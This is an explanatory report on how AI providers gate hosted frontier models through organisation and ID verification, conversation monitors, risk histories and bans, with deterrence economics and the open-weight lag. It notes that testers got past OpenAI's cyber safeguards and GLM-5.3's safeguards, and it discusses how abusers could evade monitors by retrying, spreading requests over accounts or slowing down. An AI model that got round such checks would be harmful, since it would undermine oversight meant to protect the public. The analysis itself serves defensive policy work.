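# Organisation verification, persistent risk histories and permanent bans for controlling access to hosted frontier AI models

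## What does it mean to gate a hosted model, and against whom?

Gating an AI model means making access to it, or to some of its capabilities, depend on who the user is or how the user has behaved. Companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models, widely adopted the practice in 2025 and 2026. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, now ask some customers for company records or a passport before unlocking certain models. They also reserve their most sensitive capabilities in cybersecurity and biology for vetted users. Gating is difficult because the people these companies want to keep out often ask for much the same help as the people they want to serve.

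Providers control access mainly through four measures. Organisation verification confirms that a company or institution exists in official records and that the applicant may act for it. Residency and sanctions screening checks customers and their owners against the places and names that a provider may not or will not serve. A persistent risk history stores signals about a user's past conduct, which can affect how the provider treats later requests. A permanent ban ends a user's access for good, provided that the provider can recognise the user if they return.

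### Hosted and open-weight models

All four measures depend on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on the provider's servers, and users send it requests over the internet. The provider can therefore record or refuse any request, or close the account that sent it.

An open-weight model is released as a file containing its weights, the numbers that training produced. Anyone who downloads the file can run the model on their own hardware, retrain it to stop it refusing requests, and pass it on. The publisher sees none of this and cannot recall the copies. A licence may forbid misuse, and a company that rents out the model on its own servers may check its customers, but a user it turns away can get the same file elsewhere.

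A company that hosts its model can withdraw it from everyone and later restore it to chosen users, which the publisher of an open-weight model cannot do. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline in June 2026, within days of unveiling them, to comply with a Trump administration directive against their use by foreign nationals. All users lost access, not only foreign nationals. Two weeks later the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

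This control lasts only while the weights stay on the provider's servers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes containment measures, which prevent theft of the model, from deployment measures, such as filters and usage monitoring. Gating is a deployment measure, but it depends on containment because anyone who steals the weights effectively has an open-weight model.

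Gating also achieves little if an abuser can find an equally capable model elsewhere. Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert and former security chief at Facebook's parent company, raised this objection to the Fable 5 shutdown. He had reviewed Amazon's analysis of the model and found no risks beyond those of other publicly available models, including Chinese ones, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). The objection is strong where other models present the same risks, but whether they do needs checking for each new model. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had concluded by September 2026 that its next model, Astra, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first model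 OpenAI placed at that level. Gating is useful for a model well ahead of the open-weight ones, but only until they catch up.

### From one ID check to tiers of access

In April 2025, OpenAI, which already screened new sign-ups against sanctions lists, introduced Verified Organization, a check that unlocked its advanced models for developers. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), the check required a government ID from a supported country, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI said it added the check because a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its usage policies.

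The next step came in cybersecurity, where OpenAI announced Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, according to Machine Herald (2026). A trusted access programme like this one gives verified users capabilities that stay blocked for everyone else.

In April, Anthropic and OpenAI took different views of how many users to admit. Anthropic warned that its Mythos Preview model was too good at finding and exploiting security flaws for a wide release, and gave access to about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* puts the first group at about 50 partners, with about 150 more announced in June. OpenAI planned to give access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, and added tiers with stricter verification. Also in April,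 Anthropic began asking some ordinary consumers for a government ID and a live selfie, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*.

That summer, OpenAI at first offered its GPT-5.6 Sol model only to customers the Trump administration had approved, O'Brien reported. The company said that this should not become the long-term default, and it released the model broadly in July.

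By then each company was offering one model under different rules. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as the same underlying model as Fable 5, with safeguards lifted in some areas. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two tiers for approved defenders. Daybreak Blue adjusts the safeguards on general models for authorised defensive work, while Daybreak Red gives access to a specialised security model and permits offensive work, according to The Stack's *OpenAI rolls out new access levels*.

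What the same model will do depends heavily on the access tier. According to the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the safety report OpenAI released with the model in September, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a proof-of-concept exploit (a working demonstration that an attacker could use a flaw) under standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue. By November Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organisations, and security teams could apply for advanced cyber capabilities on several other Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

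### Accounts, people, organisations and end users

A provider has to decide what to count as a user. The account is the easiest unit, since requests are already tied to accounts. But one person can open several accounts, several people can share one, and a thief can take one over.

Identity verification ties an account to a person through a government ID and usually a live selfie, which makes it harder for one person to hold many verified accounts. According to OpenAI's help page *API Organization Verification*, each individual may verify only one account or organisation, and repeated attempts may lead to blocked access.

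A provider can check an organisation's legal name, address and registration or tax number against official records, but these details don't identify the person using the model. According to *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic asks anyone verifying on behalf of an organisation for its registration details and their own photo ID. This check still covers only one representative, and an approved organisation may employ hundreds of other people.

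End users are the hardest for a provider to identify because many of them use products that other companies build on the provider's API, the interface through which those companies' software sends requests to the model. A tutoring app with thousands of students may look to the provider like a single customer, and banning that customer for one student's conduct would cut off all the others. OpenAI lets developers attach a "safety identifier", a label for each end user, to the requests they pass on. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company can use this label to trace conduct to one end user and act against that user alone. But the provider learns very little from the label if the developer issues a new one to anyone who signs up again.

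OpenAI avoids the problem for its most sensitive capabilities by keeping end users out. In its instructions for Daybreak, it tells approved organisations not to enable access for customer-facing applications or third parties. Security firms that use the models on a client's behalf keep the access themselves, under the terms in OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*.

### Who the abusers are

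The right unit to check depends on the abuser. The least skilled abuser is the curious novice, who probably has only one identity to use. OpenAI's biology safeguards are largely meant to stop novices from making or acquiring a known biological threat. In cybersecurity, OpenAI also wants to stop moderately skilled people with few resources from attacking large numbers of poorly defended targets.

A criminal who works for profit can keep replacing lost accounts as long as each new one costs less than it earns. State-backed groups are more patient, and they have better identity and company documents because a state can issue genuine passports and register genuine companies. Biometric Update noted that before OpenAI launched Verified Organization, it had announced that it would remove accounts of users from China and North Korea whom it suspected of malicious uses, including surveillance and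 influence operations.

A competitor with no interest in weapons or hacking can still collect a model's answers in bulk and train its own model to imitate them, which researchers call distillation. The questions may be ordinary, so the evidence is in their volume and pattern. VKTR reports that Fable 5 reroutes some distillation requests to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, as it does with some requests about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

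A banned user who returns may be any of these people. The provider has already judged their conduct, but it still has to recognise them behind a new or borrowed identity.

Insiders and account thieves fit the scheme less well, because they misuse access that someone else obtained honestly. OpenAI includes insiders and compromised trusted identities in its threat models for Astra. Thieves also have more reason to steal a verified account when it unlocks more.

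### Why checks on single requests are not enough

Most safeguards check the request before they check the user. OpenAI trained the GPT-5.6 models to refuse dangerous requests, and it also runs separate monitors on conversations. A fast classifier first flags conversations that touch on biology or cybersecurity. A slower model then checks the answers in those conversations and blocks any that fall into a forbidden category.

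On OpenAI's own test set, this system flagged 80.6% of the high-risk cases in cybersecurity and 94.8% of those in biology, a measure called recall. OpenAI made the test deliberately hard, using borderline cases from real traffic, conversations its investigators had picked out, and synthetic examples. The monitors may therefore miss a smaller share of cases in everyday use, but they may miss a larger share when an attacker studies them and adapts.

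How well a monitor that misses one in five harmful requests protects a model depends on what happens after a block. Suppose the misses are random and an attack needs ten successful steps. The chance of all ten getting through on the first attempt is about one in ten million. But if a blocked user can simply try again, each step takes five attempts on average, and the whole attack takes about fifty. About forty of those requests would be blocked, all from a single account, but the provider can only see this pattern if it keeps a record instead of treating each request in isolation.

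OpenAI's case for its safeguards rests on this kind of repetition. In biology, the company hypothesises that an attacker would need tailored troubleshooting across many steps, so frequent refusals or bans would add "meaningful friction". In cybersecurity, it expects serious help to take dozens to hundreds of turns, with the attacker's effort rising steeply if every turn needs a new way round the safeguards. OpenAI is predicting how attackers would behave, without a count of how many gave up. The argument is also weakest when the safeguards' misses are not random, because an attacker has to find a method that works on many different requests only once, so OpenAI concentrates on blocking such methods. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, still got past the cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing before launch.

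A user can cause harm by combining steps that are each permissible and spreading them over several sessions, accounts and products, as OpenAI acknowledges in the Astra card. For example, defenders routinely look for flaws in a program and test whether they can be exploited, but an attack can begin with the same steps. Keeping a record for each account helps the provider connect the steps, unless the user divides them among several accounts. The provider then needs a way to tell that the same person or organisation is using those accounts.

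OpenAI therefore also acts against accounts. When an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may monitor it more closely or apply stricter blocking, and in more serious cases may suspend or ban it. The prospect of suspension or a ban may deter some abusers. Mistakes do more harm at this level, because a wrong ban can take away a tool that a user's work depends on, while a wrongly blocked answer may waste only a few minutes.

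A false positive is a legitimate user whom a check wrongly flags, blocks or bans, and a false negative is an abuser whom it lets through. Recall reflects only the false negatives. To judge how reliable a flag is, a provider needs the check's precision, the share of flagged users who are abusers. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all users who are abusers. When abusers are rare, a check with high recall can still flag more legitimate users than abusers. OpenAI's recall figures don't show precision on ordinary traffic, because a test set full of hard cases has a different base rate.

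Repetition also makes honest users more likely to be flagged by mistake. A security researcher who asks about exploits all day gives a monitor many chances to raise a flag, just as a persistent abuser does. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" and accepts that its automated systems may flag valuable defensive work. It gives this as its reason for expanding its trusted access programmes.

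## When does the threat of losing access deter an abuser?

The threat of a ban deters an abuser only if they would lose more from the ban than they gain from the abuse. Economists have analysed crime this way since the 1960s, and the same approach helps compare the measures a provider can take.

### What one account is worth to an abuser

Suppose abuse is worth v dollars a day to the abuser, after the cost of the service, and each day the provider has a probability p of detecting the abuse and closing the account. The abuser is certain to profit on the first day, still has the account on the second day with probability 1 − p, on the third with probability (1 − p)², and so on. These probabilities add up to an average life of 1/p days, so one account yields about v/p dollars before the provider closes it.

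The abuser has to weigh two costs against this yield: the cost, c, of a new identity that the provider will accept, and the value, L, of the lawful access that the abuser loses with the old account and can't regain with a new one. Abuse stops being profitable when c + L is greater than v/p.

With v = $50 and p = 0.1, an account lasts ten days on average and yields $500. If a new account costs $5, the abuser makes $495 on each one and can treat bans as a business expense. If a usable identity costs $600, the abuser loses $100 on each one and has no reason to buy it. The break-even cost depends heavily on how quickly the provider notices:

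| Daily chance of detection (p) | Average life of an account | Yield at $50 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 days | $5,000 |
| 5% | 20 days | $1,000 |
| 10% | 10 days | $500 |
| 20% | 5 days | $250 |
| 50% | 2 days | $100 |

Verification works mainly by raising c, because an abuser who has used up one identity must buy, borrow or forge another. Residency and sanctions screening also raises c, but only for people who would need someone else's papers to pass. Monitoring and risk histories raise p. A ban that follows the person to any new account raises L.

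Most people already have one identity they can use with little expense or effort. A high c therefore deters a second abusive account more than a first. Before a first offence, an abuser mainly stands to lose L.

Slow enforcement weakens deterrence. If the provider takes a week to confirm each detection and the abuser carries on in the meantime, every account yields another $350. The total is then $850, so even the $600 identity is worth buying.

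Abusers can also slow down. If cutting their earnings to $25 a day reduces the daily chance of detection to 2%, each account yields $1,250, and abuse is profitable again when an identity costs $600. The provider has still halved the amount of abuse, though some continues.

### Certainty and severity

The formula is a version of a model from the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In the model, the public chooses the size and form of the punishment and how much to spend on police and courts, which affects the chance of catching and convicting an offender. In the simplest case, a crime isn't worthwhile when the chance of punishment multiplied by the offender's loss exceeds the gain. An abuser gains v per day from an account and loses c + L if punished, so abuse isn't worthwhile when p(c + L) is greater than v, which is the earlier condition rearranged.

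The Encyclopedia of Law and Economics explains that the best amount of crime in Becker's model is not zero, because fighting crime also costs money. Becker later added that the state should consider how likely it is to punish innocent people. A provider faces the same limits. It can usually raise p by flagging more accounts, but some of the extra accounts will belong to honest users, and a larger L makes each of those mistakes more harmful.

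In theory, the certainty and severity of punishment are interchangeable for an offender who cares only about the average outcome. A provider could halve its detection rate, double the penalty and deter just as much abuse. This would appeal to providers because permanently closing an account costs them far less than monitoring accounts closely.

Research on crime suggests that this would be a bad trade. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), published by the National Institute of Justice, a US government research agency, concludes that the certainty of being caught deters far more than the punishment does. It adds that even a very harsh sentence deters poorly if offenders see only a slim chance of capture. These conclusions are based on the criminologist Daniel Nagin's review of the evidence, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). In *Deterrence*, Nagin later narrowed the finding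 to the certainty of apprehension, as distinct from the consequences that follow it.

A review from the research company NSI (2024) ranks the likelihood of punishment as the strongest deterrent, followed by its speed and then its severity. It also notes that people's estimates of the risk often significantly affect how much they break rules. People can respond only to the risk they perceive, so a provider that detects abuse reliably but secretly may stop many abusers without deterring any newcomers. Visible warnings could help, although they also show a determined attacker where the limits are.

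This research concerns police and prisons, and its numbers are unlikely to carry over to AI accounts, because a ban is much milder than a prison sentence and a provider can impose it within minutes. But the main reason to doubt that harsher penalties deter people also applies to bans: a distant or unlikely penalty has little effect on someone who expects to get away with it.

A permanent ban may deter abuse only slightly more than a long suspension does. Suppose that lawful access is worth $30 a month to a user who can't replace it. At a 10% daily chance of detection, a one-year suspension costs the user $360, less than the $500 that abuse yields before detection. A permanent ban costs more than $500 after 17 months, so it could deter a user whom the suspension wouldn't. At a 1% daily chance, abuse yields $5,000, and the ban would take almost 14 years to cost as much. Few people considering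 abuse will give much weight to access that far ahead.

How well a permanent ban deters an abuser depends on how hard it is to regain access. If a new $5 account restores full access, the ban costs the abuser only $5, however valuable the access is. A provider that permanently bans users for minor breaches also has no further penalty to threaten for serious ones, so a user who has already committed a minor breach has less reason to avoid a serious one.

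### When new names are cheap

The cost of a new identity affects even honest users who never buy one. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modelled a large online community whose members meet in random pairs and either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators earn 1 each. When a cheat meets a cooperator, the cheat earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Two cheats earn nothing. Everyone can see each name's past behaviour.

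When members of a community can't change their names, they can make cooperation the best choice by refusing to cooperate with anyone who cheated in the previous round. But if new names are free, a cheater can return under a new name as an apparent newcomer. The community then has to treat newcomers badly for a while, so that a new name is worth less than an old one with a good record. Friedman and Resnick call this making newcomers "pay their dues".

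"The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" proves that, in a large community where people sometimes make mistakes or a few members are malicious, no stable arrangement produces significantly more cooperation than one in which newcomers accept poor treatment until they have built a reputation. If newcomers replace a tenth of the members each round, the community loses about 5% of the value of full cooperation, and honest newcomers bear most of this loss.

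An AI provider can impose its own dues by giving new accounts low usage limits, stricter filters or no access to sensitive capabilities. Friedman and Resnick found such slow starts less efficient than dues that pass from newcomers to established members. The dues in their model benefit the members who collect them, whereas a usage limit only withholds something from the newcomer.

A provider could instead charge an entry fee, but a fee high enough to deter a rich abuser may exclude a poor honest user. In Friedman and Resnick's example, losing the same amount of money hurts wealthy members only a hundredth as much as poor ones. The fee would have to be at least 100 to stop a wealthy member from cheating and rejoining, but a poor member gains only about 10 from a lifetime of cooperation and so would never join.

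Verification can avoid much of this problem because it is easier for honest users than for repeat abusers. An honest person with a passport can complete the check in a few minutes. A banned person needs another passport and usually another person who matches it. This advantage disappears for honest people without an accepted document, since c may be as high for them as for an abuser.

Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier, which gives each person a single name within one community. The name need not reveal who the person is. An intermediary checks that the applicant has not received one before, then uses a cryptographic method called a blind signature to certify the name without seeing it. Other members can check the certificate, and anyone who abandons their certified name has to return without a certificate. OpenAI's limit of one organisation per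 government ID every 90 days is a looser version of this idea without the anonymity.

They also mention a bond, a deposit that a member forfeits for bad behaviour. They prefer entry fees for open online communities because a bond needs a central authority to judge misconduct. The provider of a hosted model is already such an authority. A refundable deposit would raise L directly, though it would still exclude people who could not afford it.

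### One abuser with many accounts

Abuse is also harder to detect when identities are easy to create. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many independent users. John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* examines this problem in peer-to-peer systems, where computers connect directly to one another and spread a task over several machines for protection. This protection fails if one attacker secretly controls most of those machines.

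Douceur showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, one attacker can always pose as many participants, except under unrealistic conditions. For example, a network could ask every supposed participant to solve a hard puzzle, but an attacker with ten times the computing power of an ordinary participant could pass as ten of them. The test would work only if everyone had about the same computing power and had to solve the puzzle at the same time.

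A company that hosts a model acts as a central authority because it decides who may open an account, but it still has to know whether two accounts belong to different people. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, trusted certification is the only approach that could completely eliminate Sybil attacks, in which one person uses several identities, but Douceur gave no method for ensuring that each person receives only one certificate. In practice, that takes a manual or in-person check, which can be expensive at scale. The authority must also find and revoke stolen identities.

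Splitting work among accounts also hides a pattern of blocked requests. Forty blocks spread across twenty accounts leave only two on each, which may look like the record of an honest security researcher. Twenty accounts cost $100 at $5 each and $12,000 at $600 each. Verification can therefore raise p as well as c, by making it too expensive to spread blocked requests across many accounts.

### Which abusers have something to lose?

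Curious novices are in some ways the easiest people to deter. Many use the same account for study or work, so a ban would also end their lawful access, and few have a second identity ready. But people who act on impulse may never weigh the penalty against the gain. A warning or an ID check at the moment of the request may deter them more effectively than a severe penalty later, because it interrupts the impulse.

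The formula fits a criminal who works for profit well, but L is often zero, because an account opened only for fraud or hacking has no lawful use that its owner would miss. The provider then has to rely on c and p, which may not be enough when abuse is very profitable. An account that earns $5,000 a day and has a 10% daily chance of detection yields $50,000 on average, far more than a false identity is likely to cost. Even with a 90% daily chance of detection, it yields about $5,600.

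The threat of a ban is unlikely to deter state-backed groups. They can pay almost any c, and a state that issues genuine passports may pay very little. The groups' gains are also hard to measure in money. A ban can still interrupt an operation or expose the accounts connected to it.

A competitor that wants to copy a model through distillation needs a large volume of answers, which raises the chance of detection unless it spreads the requests over many accounts. If its engineers also depend on the model for ordinary work, a ban on the whole company could be a serious loss. The threat of a ban does not deter a company in a country the provider doesn't serve, because that company has no lawful access to lose.

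Users who return after a permanent ban have already lost L. The provider can threaten them only with the cost of another identity and the loss of whatever they have built up on the new account.

When an account is stolen, the thief pays c, the price of the stolen login, while the rightful owner bears L if the account is banned, so a harsher ban does more harm to the owner without adding any deterrence. An insider who misuses an employer's access is in a similar position, but may lose their job if the employer finds out. Telling the organisation which of its users caused the problem could therefore deter an insider better than banning the organisation.

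### Deterrence, incapacitation and delay

Deterrence means that a person decides not to try, or not to try again. A ban can reduce abuse even when it deters no one, because it can deny access to people who are still willing to try. This is incapacitation. For example, the National Institute of Justice says that prison keeps offenders off the street but is unlikely to deter future crime.

A ban is weaker than imprisonment because the abuser can look for another way in, so it often only delays them. If an account lasts ten days on average and a replacement takes three days to arrange, the abuser is active for ten days in every 13, or 77% of the time. If a replacement takes 30 days, the figure falls to 25%. Verification can therefore reduce abuse by making new identities slow to obtain, even when the abuser is willing to pay for them.

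Delay gives less protection against an abuser who needs to succeed only once. Suppose a harmful project needs ten days of access and the provider has a 10% chance of stopping it each day. The project has a 35% chance of finishing on one account. If the abuser saves the work and continues on a new account after each ban, the project will probably finish, using about one extra identity. If a new identity costs $600, that may end a scam that brings in $500, but it will hardly affect a project that the abuser values at a million dollars.

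Providers can't use the number of bans or a fall in detected abuse to tell these effects apart. Detected abuse may fall because abusers gave up, are waiting for new accounts, learned to avoid detection or moved to another model. To show deterrence, a provider would need evidence that some people could have continued but chose not to.

### Moving to an open-weight model

An excluded user who moves to another company's hosted model may face similar checks there. They can avoid checks more completely by using an open-weight model, since anyone can run a copy in private. The abuser then benefits from the hosted model only to the extent that it is more useful to them than the open-weight one.

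Suppose that an abuser could make $50 a day with the hosted model and $40 with an open-weight one. The hosted model's advantage is $10 a day, or $100 over the expected life of an account with a 10% daily chance of detection. An identity that costs just over $100 would drive the abuser away, but this would prevent only $10 worth of abuse a day because the other $40 worth would continue on the open-weight model. If the open-weight model brings in only $5 a day, an identity must cost more than $450 to deter the abuser, but deterrence would prevent $45 worth of abuse a day. Abusers are therefore easiest to drive away when this prevents the least abuse. The provider also can't observe what abusers do after they leave.

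How much gating can achieve therefore depends on how far hosted models are ahead of open-weight ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares public models on an index that combines many tests. As of 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a hosted model had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights were released on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Several major open-weight models were between two and six months behind at release.

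Other measurements give a longer lead. The research group Epoch AI found in May that open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the frontier since January. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April. The choice of tests explains some of the difference. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public data and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, so private tests may better indicate what an abuser would lose by switching to an open model.

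General scores are also a poor guide to a particular danger. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 performed about as well as hosted models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it used fewer such tests.

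The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with the comparable hosted models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Price is therefore unlikely to stop an excluded abuser from switching to an open-weight model.

By October, the leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3. It scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, about the level of the best hosted models six to seven months earlier, while the newest hosted models scored 171 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Models at GLM-5.3's level are already dangerous, because researchers at Epoch AI used it to turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

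Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos Preview model in April, and the defenders who had access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026). About five months after the restriction, the paper concluded that GLM-5.3 also had strong capabilities for building complete attacks on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of the researchers' simulated tests. Account checks on Mythos Preview could not prevent misuse of GLM-5.3, but they had given defenders several months to find and fix flaws first.

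If the same lag holds, an open-weight equivalent of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, would arrive in about March or April 2027. That date is an extrapolation, and AISI warned in July that past gaps don't show whether open-weight developers will match the largest recent jumps. These estimates are also of little use for biology, where a provider would need separate evidence of how much an excluded user could still do.

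## How is an organisation verified, and what does verification prove?

Verification makes it harder for an abuser to return under a new identity only if they can't easily pass the check a second time. OpenAI and Anthropic both divide the check into business verification, which covers the organisation, and identity verification, which covers the person applying. OpenAI may ask for one or both, depending on the product. Advertisers, for example, currently need only business verification.

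### From the company register to the selfie

The applicant first enters the organisation's legal name, exactly as it appears in official records, with its address and often a tax or registration number. OpenAI also asks what the organisation does or how it intends to use the models. OpenAI may then check the answers against official registration or tax records and ask for business documents.

A match shows that an organisation with that name and number exists. It does not show that the applicant represents the organisation, because in many countries anyone can look up these details. OpenAI may therefore ask for evidence that the applicant is authorised to complete the verification. For its cybersecurity programme, Anthropic relies partly on the organisation's account. An owner or administrator of that account must apply, using the organisation's email domain if it has one. This shows that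 the applicant controls a company account, which is weaker evidence of authorisation than a director's signature.

The representative then photographs a physical, unexpired government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Both companies use Persona, an identity-checking company, and refuse scans, photocopies and digital driving licences. In *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a 2025 thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer quoted Persona as saying that it typically compares the data on the ID with official databases, tests whether the selfie shows a live person, and compares the face with the ID photo.

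Finally, OpenAI may screen the applicant for compliance and other risks, including nationality and ownership problems under sanctions rules. It then approves the application, declines it or asks for more information.

| Step | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Name and number match official records | The organisation exists on paper | Whether it does any real business, and for whom |
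| Proof of authority | The applicant may act for the organisation | What its other staff will do with the access |
| Government ID | The applicant has a document that looks genuine | Whether it is forged, stolen or borrowed |
| Live selfie | The applicant resembles the person on the ID | Whether the applicant is a lookalike, and who will use the account later |
| Compliance screening | The provider found no listed name or known risk | Hidden owners and future conduct |

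An abuser could pass every step without forging a document by registering a company and paying someone to act as its director. An honest company could also pass and later resell its access, or have its login stolen. Verification can't detect intentions that aren't on record. It mainly helps by giving the provider a person and an organisation to hold responsible, and by making an abuser use up an identity with each account.

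OpenAI has tightened this second constraint. It originally let each ID verify one organisation every 90 days, so one cooperative person could verify about four organisations a year. It now allows only one account or organisation per person, so an abuser who pays people for the use of their IDs needs a new person for each account.

The stricter rule also affects honest people with more than one account. In *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer who had verified a personal account could not then verify a business account. OpenAI's support staff suggested using another ID or waiting 90 days. Waiting would not help under the present rule, and a one-person firm, unlike a larger one, has no other owner who could verify instead.

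### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Access to stronger capabilities should require more evidence than a company number and a passport. Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work. On 6 October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced a new version of its trusted access programme, which lets security professionals apply for fewer blocks.

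The older version had a single level of access. In September, a classifier interrupted a session run by the German security blogger Sebastian van de Meer and passed the work to a weaker model. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, van de Meer (2026) described applying that day and gaining access after an identity check.

The programme now has three tiers, according to Anthropic's help page for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*. Two cover penetration testing, in which a team of specialists, called a red team, attacks a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

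| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
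| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Applicants for Defense Access verify their identity or business, describe their security work and accept the terms. The evidence for Red Team Access depends on the applicant.

An established security firm needs just one proof in its own name: membership of a recognised industry body, an accreditation for penetration testing, a recent credit in CVE (the public catalogue of software flaws), or authorisation to assign CVE numbers.

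A smaller firm without any of these must meet four conditions. Its registration must be at least a year old, and it must have public information about its testing services. It also needs at least two testers with recognised certificates in offensive security, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

A company with its own red team must prove that it runs a serious security programme. It can submit a current security certificate or audit report, the cybersecurity section of its annual report, or evidence of a bug bounty programme that has run for at least a year. It must also name the team and its leader, give the approximate headcount, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must show the team's skill through certificates, public work or a redacted test report. A critical infrastructure operator must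 also show that it is listed in its sector's register.

Government red teams provide the same details about themselves, their authorisation and their skill, but don't have to prove they have a wider security programme.

Most of this evidence shows competence, and a capable criminal could also earn a certificate or find a flaw worth a CVE credit. But the evidence takes time to accumulate, and a firm that abuses its access could lose a reputation or accreditation that it can't quickly replace. This makes a new identity harder to build and a ban more damaging. The one-year rule also delays anyone who sets up a company to get access, unless they can take over an older one. Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently, such as a public register, and usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot.

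For Specialized Access, the applicant must show that it is authorised to test systems such as power grids or interbank transfers, and explain what it can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews every application in depth with the US government. A foreign operator may hesitate to describe its weakest systems to the US government, even if it is entitled to test them.

### Protecting access after approval

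Someone who hijacks an approved account doesn't need to pass any of these checks, so Anthropic also asks organisations to state that they have certain security controls.

Defense Access requires multi-factor authentication and the replacement of API keys at least every seven days. An API key is a secret that a customer's software uses to identify itself. A seven-day key stolen at a random moment will work for another three and a half days on average, unless the thief can also get the replacement. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant sign-in methods and stop accepting long-lived keys at this tier.

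Red Team Access requires phishing-resistant sign-in, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing network connections, and background checks on staff. Specialized Access adds malware protection on managed devices and single sign-on, which lets a company manage its employees' logins centrally.

An organisation could promise these controls and fail to apply them. Anthropic enforces some of them through its own software. For example, workspaces with Red Team or Specialized Access on its developer platform must have API keys turned off. It is much harder for Anthropic to tell whether an employer carried out its background checks.

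The user limits restrict how many people could misuse or lose the access. At the two higher tiers, an organisation may add only members of the team it named in its application. Administrators count towards the limit, and if the organisation exceeds it, every workspace loses access until the number falls. Defense Access is much looser, because one approved application on a Team plan gives access to every user.

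No tier of approval permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks or the mass destruction of data, and safeguards in other fields, such as biology, still apply. By default, everyone in the programme must let Anthropic retain data so that it can look for misuse.

If an applicant for a higher tier qualifies only for a lower one, Anthropic grants the lower tier while it reviews the rest. A rejected applicant may reapply after seven days. Anthropic may also narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

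### OpenAI's programmes for cybersecurity and biology

Daybreak, OpenAI's trusted access programme for cybersecurity, begins with similar checks, but OpenAI publishes less about what evidence satisfies them. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an organisation completes a form, and Persona then runs a "Know Your Business" check, which is a company version of the checks that banks run on customers. OpenAI then assesses the organisation's eligibility and suitability itself.

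As well as identity, OpenAI assesses the intended use, the risks and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. A large contract does not guarantee approval. OpenAI can also reject a genuine company with a poor reason for wanting access, but applicants can't easily tell in advance whether they will qualify.

Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue, the defensive tier, but not for Daybreak Red, which permits offensive work. An individual must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key. OpenAI gave existing individual users until 1 October 2026 to meet the account requirements. A stolen password is useless without the security key, but a user who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account.

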